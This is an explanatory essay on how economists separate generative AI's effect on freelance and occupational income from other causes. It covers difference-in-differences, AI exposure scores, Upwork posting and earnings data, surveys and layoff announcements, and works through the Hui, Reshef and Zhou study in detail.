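# Separating the effect of generative AI from other causes of falling occupational income

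## The problem of attribution and the logic of difference-in-differences

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, code or sound in response to an instruction. It reached the general public in 2022, and since then many people who write, translate, illustrate or program for a living have earned less. It is hard to tell whether AI caused the loss because much else changed in the same months. Economists most often use difference-in-differences, which takes the change in an affected group and subtracts the change in a comparison group over the same period.

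A freelance copywriter's income might fall from $1,000 a month in autumn 2022 to $850 a month in autumn 2023. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022, may have taken some of her work, since clients can now generate product descriptions they used to pay for. But the platform where she finds clients may also have raised its fees or changed how it ranks freelancers in search results. More people may be offering the same services. This problem is especially severe for illustrators who sell through stock-image libraries, because the catalogues keep growing. The copywriter's clients may also have cut their marketing budgets, because interest rates rose from March 2022 or because the pandemic boom in online business had ended. Any of these could have reduced her income by $150 a month, and her income alone is not enough to identify which one did.

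The causes also overlap. If a stock library grows because people upload AI-made images, the larger catalogue is a mediator, a step through which AI affects income, and subtracting its effect as if it were a separate cause would be a mistake.

To measure what AI did to the copywriter's income, we would need to know what she would have earned in a world without generative AI but otherwise the same. Economists call this the counterfactual. Nobody can observe it, so every published figure for AI's effect on income relies on an estimate of it. Confounders can bias these estimates. A confounder is another cause of income changes that moves with both AI exposure and the timing of AI's arrival, so a researcher can mistake its effect for AI's. AI exposure is a score for how much of an occupation's work AI could do or is used for, and it does not show that AI replaced anyone.

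A comparison group can remove the effect of a recession that hurts every occupation equally, but not the effect of factors that hurt exposed occupations more. A 2026 review from the Brookings Institution lists several that could each explain why employment in exposed and unexposed occupations has diverged: over-hiring during the pandemic, suitability for remote work, tariffs, and reliance on immigrant workers. Timing is also a problem. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and Simon, 2026) places the start of the deterioration before ChatGPT's launch.

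### A worked example

The figures below are invented. Writers are the affected group, and the comparison group is freelancers whose work ChatGPT could not do in 2022, such as video editors.

| Average monthly income | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writers | $1,000 | $850 | −$150 |
| Video editors (comparison) | $1,000 | $920 | −$80 |
| Difference | $0 | −$70 | −$70 |

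The editors lost $80 a month for reasons other than ChatGPT. If the writers would have lost the same $80 without ChatGPT, their counterfactual income is $920 a month, compared with the $850 they actually earned. The $70 difference, or 7.6% of the counterfactual income, is the loss attributed to AI. A simple before-and-after comparison would attribute the writers' whole $150 loss to AI.

That reasoning assumes parallel trends, meaning that both groups would have changed equally had AI not arrived. Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2023), in *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?*, state this assumption in terms of potential outcomes. Let Y(0) be a person's income without the treatment, here generative AI. Parallel trends then means that the average change in Y(0) is the same among writers as among editors. We observe this change only for the editors, so we use it in place of the writers'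 unobserved change. Writers may be richer or poorer than editors to begin with, for any reason, as long as that reason does not also make their incomes move differently over time.

Suppose companies that buy a lot of copywriting cut their budgets, and this costs writers $40 a month more than it costs editors. The calculation still gives $70, but AI is responsible for only $30 of it. Researchers can't detect this error from the four averages, so they check whether the groups had been moving together in earlier periods, though this check has its own weaknesses.

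Two further assumptions are easier to overlook. The first is that nobody reacted before the event. If clients had already stopped hiring writers in October 2022 because they expected a tool like ChatGPT, the "before" income would be too low and the estimated loss too small. The second is that AI did not affect the comparison group. An effect on that group is called a spillover. If AI caused $30 of the editors' $80 loss, only $50 of the writers' loss came from causes common to both groups. AI then reduced the writers' income by $100, but the estimate in the table is still $70.

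The assumption that both groups would have lost income equally without AI can mean equally in dollars or in percent. In the table, both groups start from the same income, so the two meanings give the same estimate. If the editors had instead started at $1,500 and fallen to $1,420, they would still have lost $80, and the estimate for writers based on dollars would still be $70. But the editors' loss would be only 5.3%. Writers who lost 5.3% would have earned about $947, which puts the effect of AI at $97, or 10.2% of that income. When the groups start from different incomes, trends that are parallel in dollars are not parallel in percent, so a researcher has to choose between them. Studies of earnings mostly use something close to percentages. *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2024), an early study of freelancers, uses the inverse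 hyperbolic sine of income, which behaves like a logarithm at high values but is also defined for months when a freelancer earned nothing.

### From four averages to a regression

With thousands of freelancers and many months of data, researchers put the same comparison into a regression:

Y_it = β(Post_t × Treated_i) + α_i + δ_t + ε_it

Y_it is the income of freelancer i in month t. Post_t equals 1 in the months after the release and 0 before it. Treated_i equals 1 for writers and 0 for everybody else. The product of Post_t and Treated_i is 1 only for writers after the release, and its coefficient β is the difference-in-differences.

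The terms α_i and δ_t are fixed effects. Each freelancer has her own α_i, which absorbs whatever about her stays constant, such as talent or native language. Each month has its own δ_t, which absorbs whatever is common to everyone in that month, such as a Christmas lull or a general fall in demand. The error term ε_it holds the rest, such as the effect of a client who paid late. In the invented example, every α is $1,000, δ drops by $80 after the release, and β is −$70. Roth and colleagues show that with two groups, two periods and the same people in both periods, the regression and the subtraction give exactly the same number.

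Fixed effects cannot absorb anything that changes over time for writers alone. If a platform raises its commission in January 2023 for writing jobs only, the change is neither constant over time for each writer nor shared by all workers in a given month, so its effect ends up in β however many freelancers are in the sample.

Adding freelancers from the same occupation also improves statistical precision much less than adding unrelated people would, because a slump in demand for copywriting affects all copywriters together. The usual remedy is to cluster the standard errors, which means calculating the uncertainty as though whole occupations, not single freelancers, were the independent units. Hui and colleagues do this with data on about 80,000 freelancers. Because those freelancers work in only a small number of occupations, and ordinary clustering works poorly with few clusters, they repeat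 the calculation with a resampling method designed for such cases.

An event study is a difference-in-differences that researchers estimate separately for each period before and after the event. The single β gives way to a series:

Y_it = Σ_k β_k(Month_k,t × Treated_i) + α_i + δ_t + ε_it

Here k counts months from the release, and Month_k,t equals 1 when month t is k months from it. The convention, which *Efficient Difference-in-Differences and Event Study Estimators* (2025) also follows, is to omit k = −1, the last period before the event, as the baseline. Every other coefficient then measures how much the gap between the groups differs from the gap in that period. The coefficients for earlier months should be near zero if the groups were moving together, and the later ones show how the effect develops. For example, monthly losses of $30, $70 and $110 in three successive quarters after the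 release have the same average as a steady loss of $70 a month. But a growing loss looks more like clients gradually adopting a tool, while a sudden drop followed by a flat line would raise the question of what else happened that month.

Both regressions divide people into treated and untreated. That is awkward for ChatGPT, which became available to every occupation on the same day and is of some use in most of them. Labour economists had met this difficulty before. A rise in the US federal minimum wage applies to every state at once, so the economist David Card compared states by how many of their teenage workers had been earning less than the new minimum. Callaway, Goodman-Bacon and Sant'Anna (2021), in *Difference-in-Differences with a Continuous Treatment*, use his study to explain designs in which everybody gets some dose of the treatment. For AI, the exposure score takes the place of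 the dose:

Y_it = β(Post_t × Exposure_i) + α_i + δ_t + ε_it

Now β is the change in income that goes with one more unit of exposure. Callaway and colleagues show that comparing high doses with low ones requires a stronger assumption than ordinary parallel trends, because the groups may respond differently to the same dose.

In a hypothetical example, translators have an exposure score of 0.8 and lose $70 a month to AI, while bookkeepers have a score of 0.3 and lose $10. The gap in losses is $60 and the gap in scores is 0.5, so the regression estimates a loss of $120 per unit of exposure. But translation clients may be unusually willing to accept machine output, so that translators would have lost $50 even with a score of 0.3. In that case, the extra exposure cost them only $20, or $40 per unit. The other $40 of the gap exists because translators lose more than bookkeepers at the same level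 of exposure. Earlier trends cannot reveal this difference, because AI was not yet affecting income in either occupation.

### Where exposure scores come from

*GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), a project led from OpenAI, is the source of the most widely used scores. It started with O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes about a thousand occupations through 19,265 tasks. For each task, raters judged whether a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) would cut the time a person needs by at least half at equal quality. They classed the task as E1 if the model alone could do this, E2 if it would take additional software built on top of the model, and E0 otherwise. Human annotators produced one set of ratings and OpenAI's model GPT-4 produced another.

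An occupation's exposure score depends on how one counts E2 tasks. Alpha counts only E1 tasks, zeta counts E1 and E2 tasks fully, and beta, the usual choice, gives E2 tasks half weight. (This beta is unrelated to the regression coefficient β.) An occupation with ten equally weighted tasks, two of them in E1 and four in E2, gets an alpha of 0.2, a beta of 0.4 and a zeta of 0.6. Across all occupations, the human ratings average 0.14 for alpha, 0.30 for beta and 0.46 for zeta. In Frank and colleagues' averages for broad occupational groups, exposure ranges from 0.069 in construction and extraction to 0.741 in computer and mathematical work.

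The half weight given to tasks that depend on software nobody has built yet is a convention. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, rebuilt the index with seven newer models and found that most of the disagreement with the 2023 ratings concerned these tasks. The version of their index calibrated to actual AI use showed fewer exposed workers than the 2023 scores when they applied the half weight, but more when they counted only direct exposure. They argue that how much weight to give these tasks is a choice that no data can settle.

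Exposure ratings also depend on which model produces them. According to Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Exposure Scores*, Yin, Vu and Persico applied the 2023 rubric with three later models, and mean exposure differed by a factor of 3.6 between them. Ratings varied most for supervisory jobs and jobs that mix physical with mental work. They were fairly stable for purely linguistic work, so the problem is smaller for studies of writers and translators. The age of the ratings is a more serious problem. Ratings based on the models of early 2023 are roughly suited to explaining incomes in 2023, but researchers still use them to explain incomes in 2026, when few people use those models.

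Felten, Raj and Seamans built their index from human abilities instead of tasks. O*NET describes each occupation as a mixture of 52 abilities, from oral comprehension to arm-hand steadiness. For an earlier version of the index, people recruited online rated how closely each ability relates to each of ten AI applications, such as image recognition and translation. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) reports 2,000 respondents, 200 for each application. For the language-model index, *How will Language Modelers like ChatGPT Affect Occupations and Industries?* (Felten, Raj and Seamans, 2023) kept only the answers about language modelling and averaged them over the abilities in each occupation, giving more weight to the abilities that matter more there. Telemarketers ranked first, followed by university teachers of English and of foreign languages.

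The new index correlates at 0.979 with the original, which covered all ten applications. It seems to separate desk work from manual work much as the original did, and it is less suited to distinguishing between kinds of desk work. The original index has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while a beta score runs from 0 to 1, so coefficients "per unit of exposure" need rescaling before they can be compared.

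Both methods start from what AI could do, but companies that run chatbots can also see what people do with them. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025), the first paper of the Anthropic Economic Index, matched conversations with the chatbot Claude to O*NET tasks. Computer and mathematical work accounted for 37.2% of the queries. About 36% of occupations showed some use in at least a quarter of their tasks, but only about 4% did in at least three quarters. The matching can't establish who was typing, so a question about diet counts towards dietitians even if it came from someone trying to lose weight.

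In March 2026 Massenkoff and McCrory, at Anthropic, combined the two approaches in a score they call observed exposure. A task counts only if it is rated feasible in the 2023 ratings and appears often enough in Claude's work-related traffic. Automated use gets full weight, and use that assists a person gets half. In computer and mathematical occupations, the feasible share of tasks was 94% and the observed share 33%. Computer programmers had the highest coverage of any occupation, at 75%, while 30% of workers had no coverage. The gap between the feasible and observed shares is a reason for caution about scores based on feasibility. As del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI and jobs*, such scores leave out the economic and legal obstacles that determine how fast people adopt the technology.

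Usage data introduce their own distortion because chatbot users are not a representative sample of the workforce. Yin and Ogut (2026), in *Who Uses AI?*, ran the same difference-in-differences regression on US employment repeatedly, changing only the platform data used in the exposure score. The estimated effect varied by a factor of 1.9, and Anthropic's consumer and business traffic produced estimates with opposite signs. Computer and mathematical occupations make up 3.4% of American employment but 52% of Claude's business conversations, so a score built from those conversations partly measures who the customers are. Usage data also capture people working with AI better than people replaced by it, because displaced workers may leave no conversations to count.

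None of these scores shows whether AI would help or harm workers. Felten and colleagues rank telemarketers as the most exposed occupation, and note that a language model could suggest what to say during a call or make the call itself. Exposed workers also differ from others in ways unrelated to AI. Just before ChatGPT's release, the most exposed quarter of American workers in Anthropic's data earned 47% more than those with no exposure. During the pandemic, unemployment had risen much more among the less exposed, who more often work in person. So a shock unrelated to AI can make the two groups' outcomes diverge. Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research* describes the scores as "conjecture" and warns that they cannot isolate AI's role in the labour market. Isolating that role depends on how more and less exposed workers are compared.

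### Why researchers looked at freelance platforms first

An online freelance platform is a marketplace for small remote jobs, such as data entry, logo design, translation or programming. On Upwork, one of the largest, a client posts a job description with the category, required skills and deadline. Freelancers send proposals or answer an invitation, and the client picks a freelancer.

Online freelance markets adjust quickly because a client on Upwork can simply stop posting jobs, while a company with a salaried copywriter has to decide whether to dismiss someone, which may take years. Upwork also displays each freelancer's past jobs, earnings and reviews, which gives researchers the monthly record that a regression with fixed effects requires. Hui and colleagues collected these histories for January 2022 to April 2023. On average, a freelancer started one job every two to three months and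 made about $200 a month.

OpenAI released DALL-E 2, which generates images from a written description, in April 2022. The image generator Midjourney followed in July, and ChatGPT on 30 November. Because the image models arrived months earlier and threatened designers instead of writers, they allow a second test of the same method on different people at a different date. To explain both results, a confounder would have to affect each group around the time of the relevant release. Each release can also distort the estimated effect of the other. Designers who had been losing work since the spring would make a poor comparison group for writers in the winter, so Hui and colleagues excluded designers from the analysis of ChatGPT and writers from the analysis of the image models.

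The platform's records leave out what freelancers earn elsewhere. If a copywriter loses two clients on Upwork and finds two others through a friend, the data show only the loss. Hui and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that few freelancers work on several platforms at once and that online and offline hiring are poor substitutes for each other, but their own data cannot show whether that still held after ChatGPT's release.

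## Before-and-after counts, surveys and layoff announcements

Most early claims that AI cut incomes had no comparison group. People counted job postings before and after ChatGPT, asked writers and translators whether they had lost work, or accepted companies' explanations for layoffs. Much of the 2026 debate still relies on this kind of evidence.

### Counting job postings

Clients posted 32% fewer projects in writing on Upwork in 2025 than in 2024, 20% fewer in translation and 27% fewer in IT and networking, according to a widely repeated count by the data company Vollna. Its Upwork Market Report covered about 2.2 million projects and found that postings fell in 11 of the 12 main categories. The Chinese technology blog 硅基观察Pro (2026) repeats all three percentages in *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了*, and Mediabistro repeats the one for writing.

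How much of the fall in writing postings appears specific to writing depends on the comparison. If each category starts at 100 postings, writing ends at 68 and IT at 73, so writing fell 7% relative to IT. Translation ends at 80, which is 10% above IT. Writing could also be compared with the whole platform. The Financial Express' *How artificial intelligence is dismantling the freelancer economy's lower rungs* cites an independent analysis, with figures that match Vollna's, in which the overall market fell by about 9%.

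| Comparison | Change in comparison | Writing, relative to it | Translation, relative to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | −32% | −20% |
| Whole Upwork market | −9% | −25% | −12% |
| IT and networking | −27% | −7% | +10% |

So the same count can support the view that AI devastated translation or the view that translators did fairly well. IT is a poor comparison group because AI can do much IT work too. If IT postings would have fallen by only 10% without AI, then under parallel trends writing postings would also have fallen by 10%, to 90, and their loss to AI would be 24%. The whole market is also a poor comparison group because it includes writing, translation and everything else that AI might have affected. Two annual totals are too few to show which categories had previously risen and fallen with writing.

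The number of postings also doesn't measure income. Upwork's figures, as reported by 硅基观察Pro, show that contracts for generative AI and creative production were up 90% in the first quarter of 2026 from a year earlier, while income per contract was down 13%, which implies that total income grew by only about 65%. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, research with Upwork from November 2026, found larger budgets and more hours in AI-related projects, so a category could lose postings and still pay freelancers as much as before.

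Counting earnings solves that problem but doesn't show what caused the change. Upwork's *AI Trends on the World’s Work Marketplace* (2025) ranks categories by the change in freelancers' earnings over a year. It treats growth as evidence that AI was helping freelancers and decline as evidence that AI was replacing them. For example, it attributes the decline in photography to image generators. But the report describes no comparison group. It also lists content writing among the categories hurt by AI, yet a later Upwork hiring report put growth in demand for content writing at 15%, mostly from high-value work. Both could be true if demand fell for cheap articles and rose for expensive ones, but then "demand for writing" is too broad a category to measure.

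### Upwork's account of its small contracts

Upwork's management, which has far better data than outsiders, blamed AI for part of the company's slowdown in 2026. According to MarketBeat's *Upwork Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), chief executive Hayden Brown told investors on 7 May that, from late February, faster adoption of AI had reduced client activity on contracts of $500 or less. She said geopolitical instability had slowed larger contracts over the same weeks.

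Chief financial officer Erica Gessert also cited tariffs, energy prices and persistently high interest rates. She said that some clients at the bottom of the market were adopting AI tools because they were under financial pressure, which makes the effect of AI harder to separate from the other causes. Suppose a bakery with a rising energy bill uses ChatGPT to write its menu and drops the copywriter it used to pay $200. The bakery might have kept her if its energy bill hadn't risen. If ChatGPT hadn't been available, it might have paid her anyway or gone without a new menu. Her lost $200 can't be divided neatly between AI and energy prices, and what would have happened without either one differs from bakery to bakery.

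To separate the effect of AI from that of the economy, Upwork had a language model classify the tasks within each job by whether AI could automate them. About 10% of client spending was at risk by this measure, down from 11% a year earlier. The measure covers only the work that remains, so it doesn't show how much has already disappeared, and it would fall to zero if AI eliminated every at-risk job. Brown herself attributed the decline partly to automatable tasks "burning off the platform".

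On the next call, Brown gave a longer list of causes: faster automation of very simple work, a weak labour market, and changes to Google's results page that sent fewer new clients to Upwork (Stock Alarm, 2026). The platform had 784,000 active clients in the first quarter (Upwork, 2026) and 763,000 in the second. Clients who switch to a chatbot and potential clients who never find the site reduce this count in the same way.

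Upwork's executives had a reason to blame the economy alone, because investors can expect a downturn to pass, while automation may be permanent. Their admission about small contracts therefore deserves some weight, and more than their reassuring 10% figure. Neither statement includes an estimate of the income that AI removed.

*The Upwork market in Q2 2026* (Ovcharenko, 2026) disputes the company's account. Ovcharenko founded GigRadar, which sells software for bidding on Upwork jobs. He counted 448,118 postings in the second quarter of 2026, 14.2% fewer than in the first. Postings for fixed-price jobs under $100 fell by 12.2%, the smallest drop of any budget band, and those for jobs over $5,000 fell by 18.8%, the largest. The median price of jobs under $500 barely changed, from $74.90 to $74.62. He concludes that AI is not hollowing out the cheap end of the market.

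His test doesn't fully test Upwork's claim. The slump in small contracts began in late February, so his baseline quarter already includes part of it, and Gessert said in May that demand had since stabilised. Comparing spring with winter may also pick up seasonal changes. The choice of period seems to matter a great deal. Between the two quarters, Ovcharenko found a smaller fall in entry-level jobs (10.9%) than in expert ones (19.1%). Vollna's figures for the first half of 2026, reported by 硅基观察Pro, show a 29.3% fall in entry-level postings and a 19.1% fall across the whole market.

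Ovcharenko also sorted jobs by what the work requires. Postings for work that needs a live human fell by 1.6%, while postings for work that a freelancer delivers as a digital file fell by 19.9%. This comparison is close to a difference-in-differences, and its result looks more like an effect of AI than the differences between budget bands do. But postings from France fell by 31% and those from Pakistan rose by 6%, which he reads as a sign of tariffs, energy prices and interest rates. That inference is also weak, because AI could also explain the difference between countries. Clients in rich countries may have adopted AI faster, and they save more when they stop paying a freelancer at Western rates.

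### Asking writers, translators and illustrators

Surveys can reach people who don't work through Upwork. In January 2024 the Society of Authors, a British trade union whose members include illustrators and translators, asked its members about generative AI. Of the translators who answered, 36% said they had already lost work because of it, and 43% said it had reduced the value of their income. Among illustrators the figures were 26% and 37%. Of the society's roughly 12,500 members, 787 responded.

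That survey covered the tools of 2023. Clementine Collett surveyed 258 published novelists for a University of Cambridge report released in November 2025. Of these, 39% thought generative AI had already reduced their income, in some cases because they had lost the other work that paid for their novel writing.

People chose whether to answer the Society of Authors' questions, and someone who has just lost a client to AI has more reason to answer. A small difference in response rates can distort the result considerably. Imagine an association with 10,000 members, of whom 3,000 have lost work to AI. If 9% of those members reply but only 5% of the others do, the association receives 270 replies from people who lost work and 350 from people who did not. It would report that 44% had lost work, when the true figure is 30%. Surveying more people would not correct this error if the two response rates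 stayed the same.

Survivorship bias works in the opposite direction. A translator who gave up last year and now works in a school has probably let her membership lapse, so she never receives the questionnaire. Nobody can tell from the replies alone which distortion is larger. An organisation could get some idea by comparing respondents' past earnings with those of all members, or by asking the same people the same questions every year.

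People who say in a survey that they have lost work because of AI are reporting both an event and a cause, and they usually know the event much better. A copywriter whose client stops writing to her may never learn whether the client now uses ChatGPT, hired somebody cheaper or ran out of money. When Upwork asked its smallest business clients why they were spending less, they talked about the cost of living, tariffs and customers who were buying food and petrol instead of their products, according to Brown on the call that MarketBeat transcribed. Freelancers who lost these clients in 2026 could easily have blamed AI, which was constantly in the news. British authors had also been reporting falling incomes to the Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society, which collects royalties on their behalf, since well before 2022, so a fall in income alone is weak evidence of a new cause.

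A more useful questionnaire would ask first whether a regular client had left or cut back, then whether the client gave a reason, and then what the reason was. Some clients say they have switched to AI, and the freelancer may have this in an email, whereas researchers with platform data see only that a contract ended. The client's explanation is not conclusive, since a struggling company might have dropped the work anyway, but it is direct evidence of substitution, which counts of postings cannot provide.

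Survey respondents can also describe changes in the work itself. A publisher may keep its translator but pay her less to correct machine output, so her income falls even though the number of jobs stays the same. On the call in Stock Alarm's transcript, Brown mentioned growing numbers of requests to "humanize" AI translations. She also cited a survey in which nearly half of freelancers said their latest job was AI-related, although only 16% of such jobs mentioned AI in the posting. A count based on the text of job postings would therefore miss most AI-related work.

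### Why companies blame AI, or avoid mentioning it

A company can give several reasons for the same layoffs, as Upwork did in May 2026. On the same call where it blamed AI for the loss of small contracts, it announced that it would cut about 24% of its workforce. When an analyst asked how this had come about, Brown, the chief executive, said that internal automation projects had made progress, that the market had become choppier, and that a leaner company could move faster, according to MarketBeat. Upwork also lowered its revenue forecast for the year and raised its profit forecast. Brown's answer could be used to classify the cuts as AI layoffs, recession layoffs or ordinary cost-cutting.

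The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas tallies American layoff announcements by the reason the employer gives. In 2025, employers cited AI for about 55,000 of roughly 1.2 million announced job cuts, or less than 5%. Employers have reasons both to overstate and to understate AI's role, so the share of cuts it actually caused could be higher or lower.

Critics use the term "AI washing" for blaming AI for cuts that a company would have made anyway. A chief executive who blames weak sales or excessive hiring during the pandemic admits a problem, and possibly a mistake, while one who says that AI now does the work tells investors that costs will stay low and that the company is ahead of its competitors. If the company sells AI products, the announcement also advertises them. The explanation may also be sincere but premature, when managers cut staff because of what they expect AI to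 do next year. In that case AI caused the dismissals, though it had not replaced anyone's work at the time.

But a company that says it has replaced people with software risks angering its remaining staff, unions and customers, and drawing attention from politicians. It can avoid this by talking about restructuring, or by not filling posts when people leave, which requires no announcement. Since March 2025, New York State has asked employers who file notice of a mass layoff whether automation was a reason. In the first months, none said it was. Employers had little to gain by saying yes, because the form has legal standing and isn't aimed at investors.

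Outsiders can check some of these explanations. If AI took over the work, output should not drop after the cuts, and the company should not advertise the same jobs again a few months later or move them to a cheaper country. The cuts should also fall mainly on the tasks that the company says it has automated. When freelancers lose work, there is usually no stated explanation to check.

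## Studies of freelancers' contracts and earnings

A platform's contract records let economists follow the same freelancers before and after ChatGPT's release and compare them with freelancers in other occupations. Hui and colleagues did this for writers on Upwork. In April 2023 they collected the public profiles of 568,647 freelancers and kept about 79,000 who had completed at least one job and worked in a single field. They dropped people whose first job paid far more or far less than the average of their early jobs, because some freelancers fake a job to start their record. The affected group offers writing, proofreading and copyediting, and the comparison group works in less affected occupations. The data cover only five months after the release.

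The table shows their estimates for writers, next to those from a second test on designers. Standard errors are in parentheses, and an estimate less than about two standard errors from zero could easily be due to chance.

| Outcome per month | Writers, after ChatGPT | Designers, after image generators |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs started | −0.020 (0.004) | −0.021 (0.005) |
| Earnings | −0.052 (0.016) | −0.052 (0.019) |
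| Chance of starting any job | −0.012 (0.002) | −0.014 (0.003) |
| Jobs, in months with work | −0.047 (0.011) | −0.018 (0.009) |
| Earnings, in months with work | −0.051 (0.033) | −0.028 (0.019) |

Hui and colleagues read most of these numbers as percentages, meaning that writers started 2% fewer jobs and earned 5.2% less than they would have without ChatGPT. An August 2023 version of the study, with 92,547 freelancers, gave the same two figures. In the third row, a writer's chance of starting any job in a given month fell by 1.2 percentage points. Hui and colleagues call this a drop of about 10% from the baseline in the published paper, but in their summary statistics 18% of freelancers work in an average month, which would make the drop nearer 7%.

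The estimate in the last row is the least precise. Among writers who found work, the change in earnings could be anything from a loss of about 11% to a gain of about 1%. The comparison is also hard to interpret because the writers who found work in spring 2023 may not be the same people who found it in autumn 2022. If ChatGPT mostly replaced the lowest-paid jobs, average earnings among those still working could rise without anyone's pay going up.

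The 5.2% estimate also depends on the control variables, which include each freelancer's past income and number of past jobs. Without them, the estimate for earnings is −0.035 with a standard error of 0.023, too imprecise to rule out zero. The estimate for jobs is more robust, at −0.015. A good reason to leave these controls out is that by March 2023 a writer's past income already reflects any effect ChatGPT had on it in January, so it is partly a mediator.

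### Months with no earnings

On average, freelancers in this sample started no job in 82% of months. Because of these zeros, Hui and colleagues used the inverse hyperbolic sine instead of a logarithm. Chen and Roth (2022) show in *Logs with zeros?* that estimates from such substitutes can't be interpreted as percentage changes when the treatment changes how many people have a zero.

If 180 of 1,000 writers get one job each in a month, and ChatGPT reduces that to 168, the number of jobs falls by 6.7%. The inverse hyperbolic sine of one is 0.88 and of zero is 0, so the average of the transformed values across all 1,000 writers falls by only 0.011, which a researcher would report as a 1% loss. With counts this close to zero, the method understates the loss.

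Hui and colleagues' own checks suggest that this happened. They also ran a Poisson regression, which estimates the change in the average number of jobs as a share of what that average would otherwise have been. The coefficient was −0.154, a fall of about 14%, although with a much larger standard error (0.060). The proportional loss may therefore be several times the well-known figure of 2% fewer jobs.

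The distortion in earnings depends on the unit of measurement. A writer whose monthly earnings fall from $200 to nothing moves by 6.0 on the transformed scale if the data are in dollars and by 10.6 if they are in cents. A fall from $200 to $190 is a move of 0.05 in either unit. Chen and Roth show that multiplying the outcome by a large factor *a* changes the estimate by roughly log(*a*) times the effect on the chance of having any earnings. Switching the writers' data from dollars to cents therefore adds 4.6 × (−0.012), or about −0.055, to the estimate. The estimated loss would rise from about 5% to about 11% with no change in anyone's income.

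This is a common problem in economics. Chen and Roth re-ran ten studies from the *American Economic Review* with the outcome multiplied by 100, and in five of them the estimate changed by more than its original size. One remedy they suggest is a Poisson regression, which gives the same percentage in any currency unit. Hui and colleagues report a Poisson regression for jobs but not for earnings, so the percentage fall in writers' average earnings is unknown and could be larger or smaller than 5.2%. The fall of 1.2 percentage points in the chance of finding work doesn't have this problem.

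### The test on image generators

For designers, Hui and colleagues used the months after DALL-E 2's release in April 2022 as the post-event period. The estimates are close to those for writers, with earnings falling by an estimated 5.2% in both groups. The match is partly luck, since each figure has a margin of error of three to four points. Without the control variables, the designers' loss of earnings shrinks to 0.022, with a standard error of 0.024.

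The test also has little data from before the event. The paper says its data start in January 2022, which leaves three months before April 2022, but its event-study graph for designers starts around October 2021, which would give six. The longer period is probably right, because the regression has about 18.5 observations per designer or comparison freelancer, and January 2022 to April 2023 is only 16 months. Even six months is too short to show whether design work usually slows down in spring and summer, or whether it had already been diverging from other work for some time.

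The release date of DALL-E 2 causes another difficulty, because US interest rates had begun to rise only a month earlier. If new businesses order many of the logos and product images on Upwork, and higher rates meant fewer new businesses, designers would have lost work at nearly the same time even without image generators. The test on designers was meant to rule out a coincidence of timing in the test on writers, but its own result could also reflect such a coincidence.

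### Matching and the previous year

Writers may differ from other freelancers in experience or price, and these differences may have affected how they fared in 2023. Hui and colleagues therefore matched writers to similar people in other occupations by past jobs, past income, education, badges, success rate and hourly rate. The loss of earnings rose to 0.074, and the loss among those who found work became clearer, at 0.083 with a standard error of 0.032. However, the badges, success rates and hourly rates come from April 2023 profiles. Losing clients to ChatGPT may have already caused a writer to lose her badge or cut her rate, and matching would then pair her with somebody who had been less successful all along. Matching also can't correct for a separate fall in demand for writing, which would affect experienced and inexperienced writers alike.

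To check for seasonal effects, Hui and colleagues also compared writers' earnings with those in the same calendar months a year earlier, instead of with earnings in other occupations. Earnings fell by 0.095 for writers and 0.170 for designers, more than in the main analysis. They present this as support for the main result, but the design no longer has a comparison group from the same period. It accounts for Christmas and summer holidays, but not for anything else that changed between the two years, including the end of the pandemic boom. One would expect larger losses if clients were spending less on freelancers in general.

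The two designs also give different results for how writers lost income. In the year-on-year comparison, writers' chance of starting any job barely changed (−0.003), while their earnings in months with work fell by 0.317. In the main analysis, the fall in the chance of work is the firmest result, and the fall in earnings among those working is the weakest.

### Did the best freelancers lose most?

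Hui and colleagues found no sign that success protected freelancers, and some sign that more successful ones lost more. Among writers, those with Upwork's "Top Rated" badge lost 0.087 more in earnings than those without it. Losses were also greater for writers with higher past income, hourly rates or success rates, but the differences by number of past jobs and by skill level were too imprecise to support a conclusion.

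The paper misstates one of these numbers when it says that each 1% of additional past income was associated with a further 1.7% loss in monthly income. The regression uses log-transformed past income, so the 1.7% applies to a rise of one log unit, which means income about 2.7 times as high. A writer who had earned ten times as much as another would have lost about a further 4% of monthly income. Under the published wording, a writer with twice the past income of another would have lost more than 100% of monthly income, which is impossible.

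In Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?*, Hui and Reshef suggest that AI narrows the gap in quality between freelancers, so clients see less reason to pay extra for a strong reputation. The larger measured loss among the best writers could also come from how the outcome was transformed. If every writer loses 10% of her working months, a writer who used to work in 60% of months loses six percentage points, and one who worked in 10% loses one point. Since most of the transformed outcome reflects whether a person earned anything, the busy writer's loss looks about six times as large, although both lost the same share of their work. Beginners with almost no work would show almost no loss. The result is good evidence against the idea that reputation protected writers, but much weaker evidence that ChatGPT hurt the best writers most.

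### Freelancers who closed their accounts

Survivorship affects platform data as well as surveys. Hui and colleagues could see only the accounts that still existed in April 2023, so their data omit people who had closed their accounts by then, along with those people's earlier earnings.

Suppose 100 writers each earn $200 a month. Because of ChatGPT, ten close their accounts and the other 90 lose 5% of their earnings. Total earnings fall from $20,000 to $17,100, or 14.5%. A researcher who collects the profiles afterwards can compare earnings before and after only for the 90 who stayed, and finds a loss of 5%. So if AI drives people off the platform, the estimate is too small. It would be too large if the comparison occupations had lost more people, for example because programmers left for salaried jobs.

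Collecting the data on a single date also leaves out later pay from contracts that are still running. Hui and colleagues assign a job's earnings to the month it started, so a long project from March 2023 may show only a few weeks of pay. If the comparison group has more long projects than the writers do, its recent earnings look too low, which also makes the writers' loss look smaller.

### Translators lost work while web developers gained

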